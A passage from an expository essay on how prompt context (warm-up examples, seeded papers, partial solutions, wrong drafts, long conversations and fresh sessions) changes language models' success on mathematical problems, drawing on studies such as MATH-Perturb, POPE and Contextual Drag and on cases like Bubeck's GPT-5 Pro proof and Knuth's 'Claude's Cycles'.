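Bayesian inference can quantify the second explanation. As Min and colleagues summarise it, Xie and others treat in-context learning as inference about a hidden concept. The model has seen many kinds of text in training, and the examples in the prompt are evidence about which kind it is continuing. The same idea can be applied to methods for solving a problem. The numbers below are invented to show what the account predicts.

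Take the equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, and suppose the model either substitutes y = x² or tries something else. If it substitutes, it succeeds 80% of the time, and if not, 2% of the time. When it sees the equation cold, it substitutes with probability 0.1. Its chance of success is then

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098, or about 10%.

Now put the solved warm-up y² − 13y + 36 = 0 in front. Suppose that, in text like the model's training data, this warm-up is 20 times as likely to come before a problem that calls for substitution as before one that does not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this factor. The odds of substituting were 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9, and they become 20 to 9, which is a probability of 20/29 or 0.69. The chance of success is now

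0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.02 = 0.558, or about 56%.

The model chooses the right method more often, but it is no better at algebra than before. A second warm-up that is just as informative and independent of the first would raise the chance of success to 78%, but no number of warm-ups could raise it above 80%, because that is how often the method works when the model uses it. A further test is to tell the model which method to use and measure how often it succeeds. If a warm-up produces a higher success rate than that, it must be doing more than helping the model choose the method.

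The same calculation shows why strong models might gain little and lose a lot. Suppose a stronger model already substitutes with probability 0.95, and compare a warm-up that favours the right method by 20 to 1 with one that favours the wrong method by 20 to 1:

| Chance of choosing the right method when cold | Success when cold | After a helpful warm-up | After a misleading warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
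| 10% | 10% | 56% | 2% |
| 95% | 76% | 80% | 40% |

The weaker model gains 46 points from a good warm-up and can lose at most 10 from a bad one. The stronger model gains 4 points from the good warm-up and loses 36 from the bad one. If evaluators choose examples by similarity, and some of those examples point to the wrong method, weak models will do better on average and strong models will do worse. This is roughly the pattern in the experiments.

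The account also fits the results with wrong answers. Film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" at random still make it fairly clear that the task is to judge the reviews. But nobody has shown that language models do this calculation when they choose a method. Real problems also rarely offer just two methods, and a model can change its approach halfway through. The calculation is best treated as a source of testable predictions.

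### Related problems that mislead

Practice on one problem can make a similar one harder. In experiments published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems with the same solution method, people received jars of 23, 49 and 3 and had to measure 20. Most used the long method again, although 23 − 3 is enough. With jars of 28, 76 and 3, the long method gives 42 instead of the target of 25. Many people who had practised the long method failed to find 28 − 3, while people without that practice rarely had trouble.

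The practised group still solved the second problem, so a test that recorded only whether answers were correct would have shown no effect. The harm became visible only when the old method stopped working.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on language models, using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Each problem was rewritten in two ways: a simple variant that changes details but keeps the method, and a hard variant that looks almost the same but needs a different method. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but now the second presenter has to be in the middle,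 which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this variant wrong in half of 20 trials, and in some of those it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the simple variants and 78% of the hard ones. Most of that drop could be because the hard variants are harder, so Huang and colleagues read 20 errors by hand and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's were due to applying the old method or the old assumptions. The originals were not in the prompt in this part of the study, so the "practice" must have happened in training. When Huang and colleagues put the original and its solution in the prompt, doing so helped models with the simple variants but sometimes misled them on the hard ones.

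This is a problem for anyone who picks warm-ups by how similar they look. When Huang and colleagues searched for the problem closest to each hard variant, using a standard measure of textual similarity, the original nearly always came first. An automatic search would therefore select the example that suggests the wrong method. Wang and colleagues chose their examples with this kind of search, which may be why those examples did so much harm.

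In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, the target problem was about people choosing chairs in a row so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The example was about pairs that must not be adjacent. The model applied the example's stricter rule and forbade any two people from sitting next to each other. A second case is less convincing, because the conclusion they criticise is correct. The target concerned eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18. The two sums add up to 36 and must differ by a multiple of 11, and with these digits the only possible difference is zero.

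Examples that models write themselves can also mislead them. Among 50 problems that their method got wrong, Yasunaga and colleagues found 8 in which the model had relied too much on one example. In another 12, the examples were relevant but contained wrong solutions. GPT-3.5 scored 34.8% on MATH with one example and 37.3% with three, so several different warm-ups may be safer than one.

Even a correct and suitable example can contain distractions. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), irrelevant numbers in the examples lowered Llama 2 models' scores on simple word problems. Models also tend to copy the form of what came before. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) showed that models, like people, reuse the sentence pattern they have just read, though this finding concerns wording, not problem solving.

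### Noticing that a problem is related

People can have a helpful example in front of them and still not use it. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in 1980 and 1983, people were asked how to save a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it have mines that a large force would set off, so he sends small groups along many roads at once.

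About 10% of people solved the medical problem without the story, and about 30% solved it with the story. When the experimenters also told people that the story might help, about 75% solved it. So most of those who could use the story did not think to do so without the hint.

The advice doesn't mention rays, but it is still a kind of hint, because only someone who knows or suspects the solution can say that this story is relevant. The order of Lupsasca's questions may have given GPT-5 Pro a similar hint. Yasunaga and colleagues' instruction to "recall relevant problems" is different, since it is equally good advice for any problem. To separate the effect of the warm-up from the effect of the hint, one could put the useful warm-up among several useless ones, with or without a remark about which of them matters. If the model solves the problem only with the remark, the person who chose the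 warm-up has contributed the knowledge of which problem is relevant, as well as an easier problem.

Comparing language models with people can also be unfair, because experimenters routinely give people instructions and practice before a test. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Andrew Lampinen, then at DeepMind, examined a case where this affected the conclusion. Earlier studies had found that models did worse than people at matching a verb to a distant subject in sentences with clauses inside other clauses. But the people had first been trained with examples, while the models were given the test sentences without any.

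When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt of Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model, it did better than the people had, including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. He also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they first met them. The earlier comparison therefore partly measured the effect of practice, which the people had and the model did not. It is unclear whether the examples taught Chinchilla something or only made the task clear, but the same doubt applies to the people's training.

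## How much do earlier results in the context help?

The examples in those tests shared at most a method with the target problem. Researchers who use a model in their own work often give it more, such as the paper they want to extend. A seeded context like this can contain anything from general background to most of the solution. For the equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, it might contain:

- background, such as a textbook chapter on quadratic equations
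- a finished result on a neighbouring problem, such as a full solution of x⁴ − 5x² + 4 = 0
- a weaker version of the result, such as a proof that 2 and −2 are solutions and that there are at most four
- the start of a solution, such as the line "let y = x², so y² − 13y + 36 = 0"

The list is only roughly ordered from least to most helpful, because how much a seed helps depends on what the model finds hard. A model that can do the algebra but never thinks of substituting might gain as much from the solution to a neighbouring problem as from the first line of the solution to the problem it is working on.

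### A weaker version of the same result

In August 2025, Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro an optimisation paper that contained a weaker version of the theorem he hoped to get. His account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* includes the whole exchange and the model's proof.

The theorem is about gradient descent, a way to find the lowest point of a function f by taking repeated steps downhill. Each step goes from x_k to x_k − η∇f(x_k), where ∇f is the slope and η sets the step size. Mathematicians have long known that for a convex function, which curves upward everywhere, the method works when η is below 2/L, where L is a limit on how fast the slope can change. The paper's new question was which step sizes guarantee that each step lowers f by no more than the step before.

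Its first version proved that this holds for η up to 1/L and showed that it can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved that it holds up to 1.75/L, closing the gap. Bubeck uploaded the first version and asked GPT-5 Pro to improve the condition without adding assumptions. In 17 and a half minutes, the model produced a correct proof for η up to 1.5/L, which closes two thirds of the gap. This was the only paper he tried, so he did not cherry-pick the success. He estimates that some experts could have done the same in hours and most would have needed a few days.

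The proof shows how close the model stayed to its seed. Write D_k for the amount by which step k lowers f, and Δ_k for the change in slope over that step. GPT-5 Pro combined three standard inequalities to get

D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ (1/L + 1/(2L) − η) ‖Δ_k‖²

The right side can't be negative while η is at most 1.5/L, so the drops can't grow. The term 1/(2L) comes from a sharp inequality for convex functions whose slope changes at a limited rate. With the ordinary inequality for convex functions in its place, the term disappears and the argument gives exactly the old bound, 1/L. Replacing one textbook inequality with a stronger one can therefore be enough to get from 1/L to 1.5/L. Bubeck also describes the proof as a variant of the one in the first version, whereas the human proof of 1.75/L depends on a clever weighting of several inequalities.

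The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 Pro a proof to modify and an upper limit of 1.75/L on the best possible bound. It also supplied the question, which Bubeck believes nobody had studied before. A request to improve a bound also suggests that improvement is possible.

OpenAI's longer-running internal models proved the 1.75/L bound from the question alone, so a strong enough model with enough time evidently didn't need the paper. It is unclear whether GPT-5 Pro needed it, because Bubeck doesn't report an attempt without it. The paper may even have hindered GPT-5 Pro by steering it towards a method that does not reach the best bound, much as practice hindered the people in Luchins's water jar experiments.

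### A finished result on a neighbouring problem

Bubeck could compare GPT-5 Pro's bound with one that people had already proved. In early 2026, Lupsasca and four other researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a problem that nobody had solved.

The problem grew out of the particle physics formula they had recently found with GPT-5.2. The formula gives a scattering amplitude for gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. Textbook arguments suggest that, at the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon spins in the opposite sense to all the others, relative to its direction of motion. The gluon paper showed that the amplitude can be nonzero if the gluons' momenta line up in a special way.

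OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how the researchers then put the gluon paper in GPT-5.2 Pro's context and asked for the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The gluon paper showed that the textbook argument has an exception, where to look for it, and what a solution looks like. It didn't contain the gravity calculation, which differs considerably from the one for gluons. For that calculation, the model used the directed matrix-tree theorem, a known result that turns a sum over tree-shaped networks into a single determinant. OpenAI calls this choice surprising. After more exchanges with the model, the researchers also found that the new amplitudes fit an infinite-dimensional symmetry that Roger Penrose had first studied in connection with gravity.

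According to Latent Space, the model produced 110 pages over about a day, and the physicists then spent three weeks checking them. Most of Lupsasca's messages accepted the model's suggestion for the next step, though at least one specified what to calculate first.

The warm-up in the black-hole experiment came from someone who knew the answer. In this case nobody knew the graviton amplitudes, so the physicists couldn't hint at the solution by choosing the gluon paper as context. If GPT-5.2 Pro usually succeeds with that paper in its context, it can solve the problem in the sense that allows help only from people who don't know the answer. The physicists still contributed expert judgement, since they knew that gluons and gravitons have a lot in common and guessed that the exception would carry over. OpenAI's account includes no attempt without the paper, so it's hard to say how much the paper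 helped.

The model had also helped to produce the earlier result it was given. Latent Space credits ChatGPT with finding the simple gluon formula, after the physicists had spent over a year on an intractable version, and with proving it in a fresh session. A chain of sessions like this can reach something far from what the people involved worked out themselves, even though every session after the first has help from earlier results.

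People can also go on helping after the first prompt. *AI and Chiral Fermions*, a blog post about a later OpenAI result, quotes the physicist Nathaniel Craig on working with GPT-6 Astra. Martin Lüscher had proved a result in 1998 for a simple class of forces, and Craig wanted to extend it to more complicated ones, including those of the Standard Model of particle physics. He proposed a strategy, then revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and the final proof was mostly Astra's. In a case like this, a list of what was in the context at the start would leave out much of the human help.

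### Steering in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes at length from his short note explaining who did what.

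The proof is based on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler number system, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov limited the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that is zero at each one. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. For example, (x − 1)³ has a triple zero at 1. If every solution is a zero that counts m times, there can be at most d/m solutions. Repeated zeros can be detected by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

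Alpöge says he came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified "toy" version of the problem, and guided the work to a setting where the whole numbers behave similarly. A chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, replaced the repeated zeros. It is unclear who thought of the chain. Alpöge writes that the ideas in the toy version "led us to examine" it, while Hindustan Times credits it to him alone. Alpöge credits Claude with working out that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X. He says Claude made tens of contributions that impressed him as much.

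This division of credit is based on Alpöge's own account. In a footnote reported by Hindustan Times, he says that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them relies on a machine-written summary. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he has not released his prompts or said how much computing he used. Without the prompts, readers can't tell how many wrong turns he corrected.

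The seed may also have included work by another company's model. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant", which thezvi attributes to OpenAI. That day, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. But *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, in the Hindustan Times, quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating as saying that at first glance the full proof uses "completely different ingredients". If both accounts are right, Alpöge took a starting idea from OpenAI's work but not much of the argument.

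The steering probably mattered. Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis in August, though Anthropic reports that it found a new result about the zeta function in the attempt. But International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and models were improving quickly enough in 2026 for a three-month gap to matter. A better model, more computing and a good choice of direction could each account for some of the difference between the two attempts.

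### Why the start of a solution can help so much

None of these cases includes repeated runs with and without the seed. Research on training comes closer to that comparison because it involves thousands of attempts at the same problems.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that succeeded. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding the beginning of a human-written solution to the prompt, after the problem. They used a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and chose problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried beginnings of several lengths and kept the shortest one that led to at least one correct answer. If none did, they used a beginning of random length, shorter than a quarter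 of the solution.

Supplying earlier results can help because the model has fewer steps left to get right. In the earlier example of a ten-step problem with even odds on each step, a model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, so its chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is only 12%. If someone supplies the first four steps, the model has a 1 in 64 chance of completing the remaining six on each attempt, and its chance of at least one success in 128 rises to 87%.

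Real solutions often have one step that is much harder than the rest. Suppose the model gets nine of the steps right 90% of the time and the remaining one only 1% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem cold is then 0.4%. What a partial solution adds depends on where the hard step comes:

| Help supplied | Hard step comes first | Hard step comes last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| First step | 39% | 0.4% |
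| First nine steps | 90% | 1% |

The length of a seed is therefore a poor guide to how much it helped. Nearly all of a problem's difficulty can lie in a small part of the solution, sometimes a single line, which a short seed may include and a seed with nine tenths of the solution may omit. The gluon paper gave GPT-5.2 Pro the exception to the textbook argument, which may have been the hard step, so it matters whether the model could have found it by itself.

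Qu and colleagues explain their own method in a similar way. The model can finish a solution when given the beginning of a human one, even if it would almost never have written that beginning itself.

They trained the model on a mixture of the hard problems with and without the added beginnings, and compared this with training on the hard problems alone. Before training, the model solved 0.57% of the hard problems in a single attempt. That may seem to conflict with 128 failures in a row, but a problem with a 0.57% chance of success would produce such a run about 48% of the time. These are the single-attempt scores after training, apparently on the problems without any help in view:

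| Problems used in training | Without partial solutions | With partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, most of the improvement came without partial solutions. Adding them raised the success rate on a single attempt by 2 points, though it raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts by nearly 10 points, from 32.9% to 42.5%. Partial solutions helped much more when the training mixture included easy problems. Without partial solutions, the model trained on that mixture kept improving on problems it could already solve and made little progress on the rest. Some of the advantage in the lower two rows might come from extra practice on hard problems, since adding a second version of each one gives the model more of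 them to train on.

Qu and colleagues also trained the model on just one hard problem and one easy one. An easy problem very similar to the hard one sped up learning slightly, while an unrelated one slowed it down a lot. Training changes the model's parameters, so this result doesn't directly show what a warm-up does within one session. But it suggests that a piece of the actual solution helps much more than practice on an easier problem.

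### Does success with a seed predict later success without one?

Suppose a model solves a problem with a seed and fails without it. People often take this as a sign that the next model will manage alone. A rough formula shows what the forecast depends on. If the only way to solve the problem goes through the idea in the seed, then

chance when cold = (chance of finding the seed's idea) × (chance of success given the seed)

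A success with the seed is evidence only about how often the model can solve the problem once it has the idea. If a model succeeds 60% of the time with the seed but finds the idea itself only once in a thousand attempts, its chance of solving the problem without the seed is 0.06%. If its successor finds the idea half the time and is otherwise no better, that chance rises to 30%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how close the model is to producing the seed itself. Bubeck could have checked this by asking GPT-5 Pro to prove the weaker bound of 1/L without the paper. A later model might also find a different route to the solution, in which case multiplying the two chances gives too low an estimate.

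There is some evidence that success with help leads to success without it. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, training on partly solved problems improved the model's unaided scores on those problems and on new ones. Its single-attempt score on the 2025 HMMT, a mathematics competition, was 37.8% when training included partial solutions and 31.0% when it did not. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, instead showed the model partial solutions as hints, had it write its own full solutions from the beginning, and trained it on the correct ones before reinforcement learning. The resulting model reached higher final accuracy on three sets of competition problems than one first trained only on its own unaided successes.

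In both studies, though, the researchers trained the model on the attempts it had made with help, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling. We can't tell from these studies whether a model without that training would have caught up.

Bubeck's internal models also support this, since they solved from the question alone a problem that GPT-5 Pro only partly solved when given a paper. But he doesn't describe them as later models, and they had hours to work.

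By October 2026, models were solving many open problems with little help. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. The output filled 722 manuscripts and included results on 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was one of the few that took more than one prompt. A year earlier, GPT-5's best research results had typically come with an expert guiding it.

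This supports the forecast less than it seems to. Understanding AI notes that only six months separated the first time a language model settled a somewhat famous mathematical problem from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. With progress that fast, almost any prediction that models would soon solve a given mathematical problem without help had a good chance of coming true, whether or not a seed had helped before. A success with a seed is useful for forecasting only if it improves on what the general trend already predicts.

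One could test this by collecting problems that a model fails cold, splitting them by whether it solves them with a seed, and counting how many in each group a later model solves cold. Qu and colleagues' problems already split this way, because for some of them no partial solution led to a correct answer.

One of their experiments is evidence against the forecast. They changed the instructions so that the model had to continue from the partial solution without repeating or rephrasing any of it. Compared with training under the original instructions, the trained model solved more problems when shown a partial solution, but fewer without one. Their explanation is that a model that restates the supplied steps in its own words also learns how to reach them. This was a single comparison with one small model, but it shows that performance with and without a partial solution doesn't always rise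 together.

The graviton paper and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are public, so later models will probably train on them. If one of those models then produces either result from a cold start, it may simply be recalling it. A fair test would need problems whose solutions stay unpublished until the later model has tried them.

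## When does a fresh session help?

Earlier text can also make a problem harder for the model to solve. A failed attempt, for example, stays in the context until the user opens a fresh session. But a fresh session also gives the model another random attempt, which might succeed even if the old text was harmless. So when a restart works, the user usually can't tell whether clearing the context or trying again made the difference.

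Let f stand for the text of a failed attempt. Asking again in the same session succeeds with probability p(x | f, b), and asking in a fresh session succeeds with probability p(x | ∅, b). If these are equal, a fresh session only gives the model another try, which the old session would also have done. If the fresh session's probability is higher, keeping the failed attempt in context lowered the chance of success.

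### Wrong drafts in the context

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured this harm by putting wrong solutions into the context. They tested 11 reasoning models on competition mathematics. They also tested the eight with public weights on science, general knowledge, code reasoning and the number puzzle Game of 24.

The wrong drafts were real ones. For each task, the researchers collected cold attempts from the three best open models and kept only the problems on which these had produced at least two right and two wrong answers. This excluded trivial and hopeless problems. Every model then tried each problem 16 times cold, 16 times with one wrong draft in the prompt, and 16 times with two. The prompt told it to check each draft before writing a new solution. These are averages over four competitions, with 60 problems in all:

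| Model | Cold | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron 32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The strongest models lost only two or three points. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly every problem, so the test is weak evidence of how it handles problems it finds hard. GPT-5 solved fewer, so a drop would have been easier to see, but on its hardest competition it scored 77% without a draft and 78% with a wrong one. When a frontier model has a fully stated mathematics problem, a restart may therefore help mostly by giving it another attempt.

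These drafts came from other models, but a user who restarts usually wants to get rid of the model's own mistakes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues also tested this case by having gpt-oss-20b revise its own answer repeatedly. Its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

To find out what the models were taking from the drafts, the researchers used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, a wrong attempt might be (7 + 8 ÷ 8) × 4, which is 32. Each answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two answers is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or replaces one number or operation. One correct answer, (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4, is one change away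 from the wrong attempt, while another, 7 × 8 − 4 × 8, is several changes away.

After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote answers that were closer to it than the answers they wrote without seeing it. This similarity is not always bad, since a correct answer can be one change away from a wrong one. But it suggests that models reuse a draft's structure even when they are trying to write something new, which is harmful when the structure is wrong.

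### Why a warning doesn't fix it

Telling the model that the draft is wrong does not reliably remove the harm. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues stated in the prompt that the draft was incorrect and warned the model not to copy its answer. Scores still fell well below the cold level on every kind of test except general knowledge, and answers in the Game of 24 still resembled the draft.

They also looked at attempts in which the model had concluded that the draft was wrong. The Nemotron models recovered much of their loss in these attempts and sometimes did better than they did cold. But gpt-oss-20b solved only 34% of the problems from the 2025 HMMT competition, compared with 59% cold. If anything, this comparison should favour the model, because it leaves out the attempts in which the model didn't recognise that the draft was wrong. A model that rejects the draft still has to find a better solution,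 and the only worked approach in its context is the wrong one.

Some remedies partly worked. In one, the model wrote a general strategy without using the draft, then kept only the draft's correct and useful steps. This brought Qwen3 32B's score on graduate-level science questions from 34% back to its cold score of 58%. On HMMT 2025, it raised Nemotron 32B to 92%, above its cold score of 80%, so even a failed draft may contain something useful. Part of that gain could come from extra computation, though, since the procedure at least doubles the amount used. With the same procedure, gpt-oss-20b reached only 46% on HMMT.

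Another remedy was to train gpt-oss-20b, on about 80,000 examples, to start over whenever it found an error in the draft. Its score with a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41% on AIME 2024, but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three competitions. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. A user can instead delete the draft, which gives the model the same chance of success as if it had never seen one.

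### Mistakes that build up over a conversation

Mistakes in a long session can also lead a model to make more of them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the more often the model made a new mistake at turn 100, although that step was no harder than any other. Very large models did well after a long, correct history, but they too made more mistakes after a history full of errors.

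The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This seems to conflict with *Contextual Drag*, where reasoning models did much worse after seeing wrong drafts. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In the running-total task, each turn is a new small sum, and Sinha and colleagues saw that the thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers. In *Contextual Drag*, the wrong draft was an attempt at the same problem the model had to solve, and the prompt asked the model to examine it.

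Models also do worse when the user supplies the details bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks into pieces and had another model, playing the user, reveal at most one piece per message. In one task, Jay is making snowballs. The user first asks only how long Jay needs, and later adds that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. On average, 15 models scored 39% lower this way than when they received the whole task at once. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then stick to those answers.

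Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times. Scores near the top of the ten runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. So the models could often still do these tasks.

One of their comparisons comes close to isolating what the old text does. After the piecemeal conversation, the user repeated all the details in a last message. That message contains everything a fresh session would need, but the earlier conversation is still in the context. On four kinds of task, the scores were:

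| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All details in one message, in a fresh session | 84% | 91% |
| Details spread over a conversation | 50% | 59% |
| The same conversation, then all details in a last message | 67% | 77% |

Repeating the details recovered about half of the loss. Removing the conversation as well added another 18 points for GPT-4o mini and 14 for GPT-4o.

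Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that accuracy fell by up to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, but they limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which is few for a reasoning model.

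Li and colleagues also replayed finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. Some of these changes must be luck. When the researchers ran 60 of their most effective edits three times under the same settings, only 72% had the same kind of effect every time. The shorter length of the replacements did not explain the gain, since padding them to the length of the original replies made almost no difference to it on a smaller set of conversations. Length alone can matter in much longer contexts. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work in which performance fell even when the extra text was blank space.

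In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models in such tests misjudge what the user wants but lose no ability. If they are right, these results apply mainly to users who leave out information at the start, and a mathematician who states the whole problem in the first message avoids most of the trouble.

### Another draw

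The benefit of retrying is easiest to see when every attempt starts in a fresh session, without warm-up problems or supplied context. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 eleven times on a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki from Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and the model got the right answer once.

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki divides the solution into seven steps and gives each run a point for every step it found. The ten failed runs averaged 2.2 points. All eleven runs did the same three pieces of work in the first 20–30% of their tokens, then diverged. Only the successful run fully found the last step, a symmetry that simplifies the whole calculation. The scores are rough, because Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code and some totals don't match the marks for the individual steps.

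One success in eleven suggests a 9% chance per attempt, but the uncertainty is large. The exact 95% interval leaves out any p so low that one or more successes would have had less than a 2.5% chance, and any p so high that one or fewer would have had less than a 2.5% chance. The two ends are the solutions of

1 − (1 − p)^11 = 0.025, which gives p = 0.2%

(1 − p)^11 + 11p(1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p = 41%.

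Even that interval is probably too optimistic, because the problem drew attention only after a run had solved it. Epoch AI had run GPT-5.4 on all 48 Tier 4 problems, and no model had solved 28 of them. If GPT-5.4 had only a 0.5% chance per attempt on each of those 28 and on Naskręcki's, eleven runs on each of the 29 problems would give 319 attempts and an 80% chance of at least one success. A single success would then be reported as one in eleven, although the true rate was one in 200.

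If the chance of success is 9%, a single cold attempt fails 91% of the time. Over the whole interval, that figure ranges from 59% to 99.8%. Such a failure correctly suggests that GPT-5.4 doesn't usually solve the problem, but it misleads someone who wants to know whether the model ever does, as one might with a dangerous ability. At 9% per attempt, it takes 32 cold attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

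Nothing in the runs showed which answer was right. The correct answer came with the words "our best guess", and the wrong ones came with similar doubts. Agreement between runs would not have helped either, because three runs gave numbers within half a percent of one another that were all more than 6% too high.

Naskręcki expects the success rate to rise. In posts reproduced by Garry's List in *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, he calls such rare successes "early birds" that indicate a radical change in quality in coming models.

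These runs were independent, but eleven tries in one conversation would not have been, and the difference can be large. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time in a fresh session, but only 10% of the time once a failed attempt is in the context. Five tries in separate fresh sessions succeed at least once 83% of the time, while five tries in one conversation succeed at least once only 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁴ = 54% of the time. Dependence can also help. If each failure came with an informative error message that raised the chance of the next try to 50%, five tries in one conversation would succeed at least once 96% of the time. The formula for pass@k assumes independent tries, so it is wrong in both cases.

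Trying a problem again in fresh sessions has limits too. Over Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5, the share of FrontierMath problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed to level off below 50%. If a model has practically no chance of solving a problem without a warm-up or added context, more fresh sessions won't help unless they contain something new.

### Carrying something over

A fresh session can start with a summary of earlier work. The physicists opened the session in which GPT-5.2 proved the gluon formula with a prompt describing what they had learned so far. According to Latent Space, the model derived the formula again and then proved it with a technique that the physicists didn't know. The second derivation was a useful check if the prompt left the formula out, but Latent Space doesn't report whether it did. Nobody tried to prove the formula in the old session or in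 a fresh one without the summary, so it is unclear how much the fresh session or the summary helped.

*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a case where the model kept a record of its own experiments. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, had been working on a problem about a grid of m × m × m points that wraps around at the edges. From every point, one can step forward in three directions. The task is to divide all these steps into three round trips, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to record each experiment's result in a file before starting the next.

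After 31 experiments and about an hour, Claude had a construction that worked for every odd m Stappers tried, and Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m. Claude's route to it shows why a record of earlier experiments can matter. In experiment 20, Claude found a solution by random search, and in experiment 25 it concluded that random search could not give a general construction. In experiment 30, it went back to the solution from experiment 20 and noticed a pattern that led directly to the answer. Knuth doesn't say whether Claude took that solution from the file or still had it in context.

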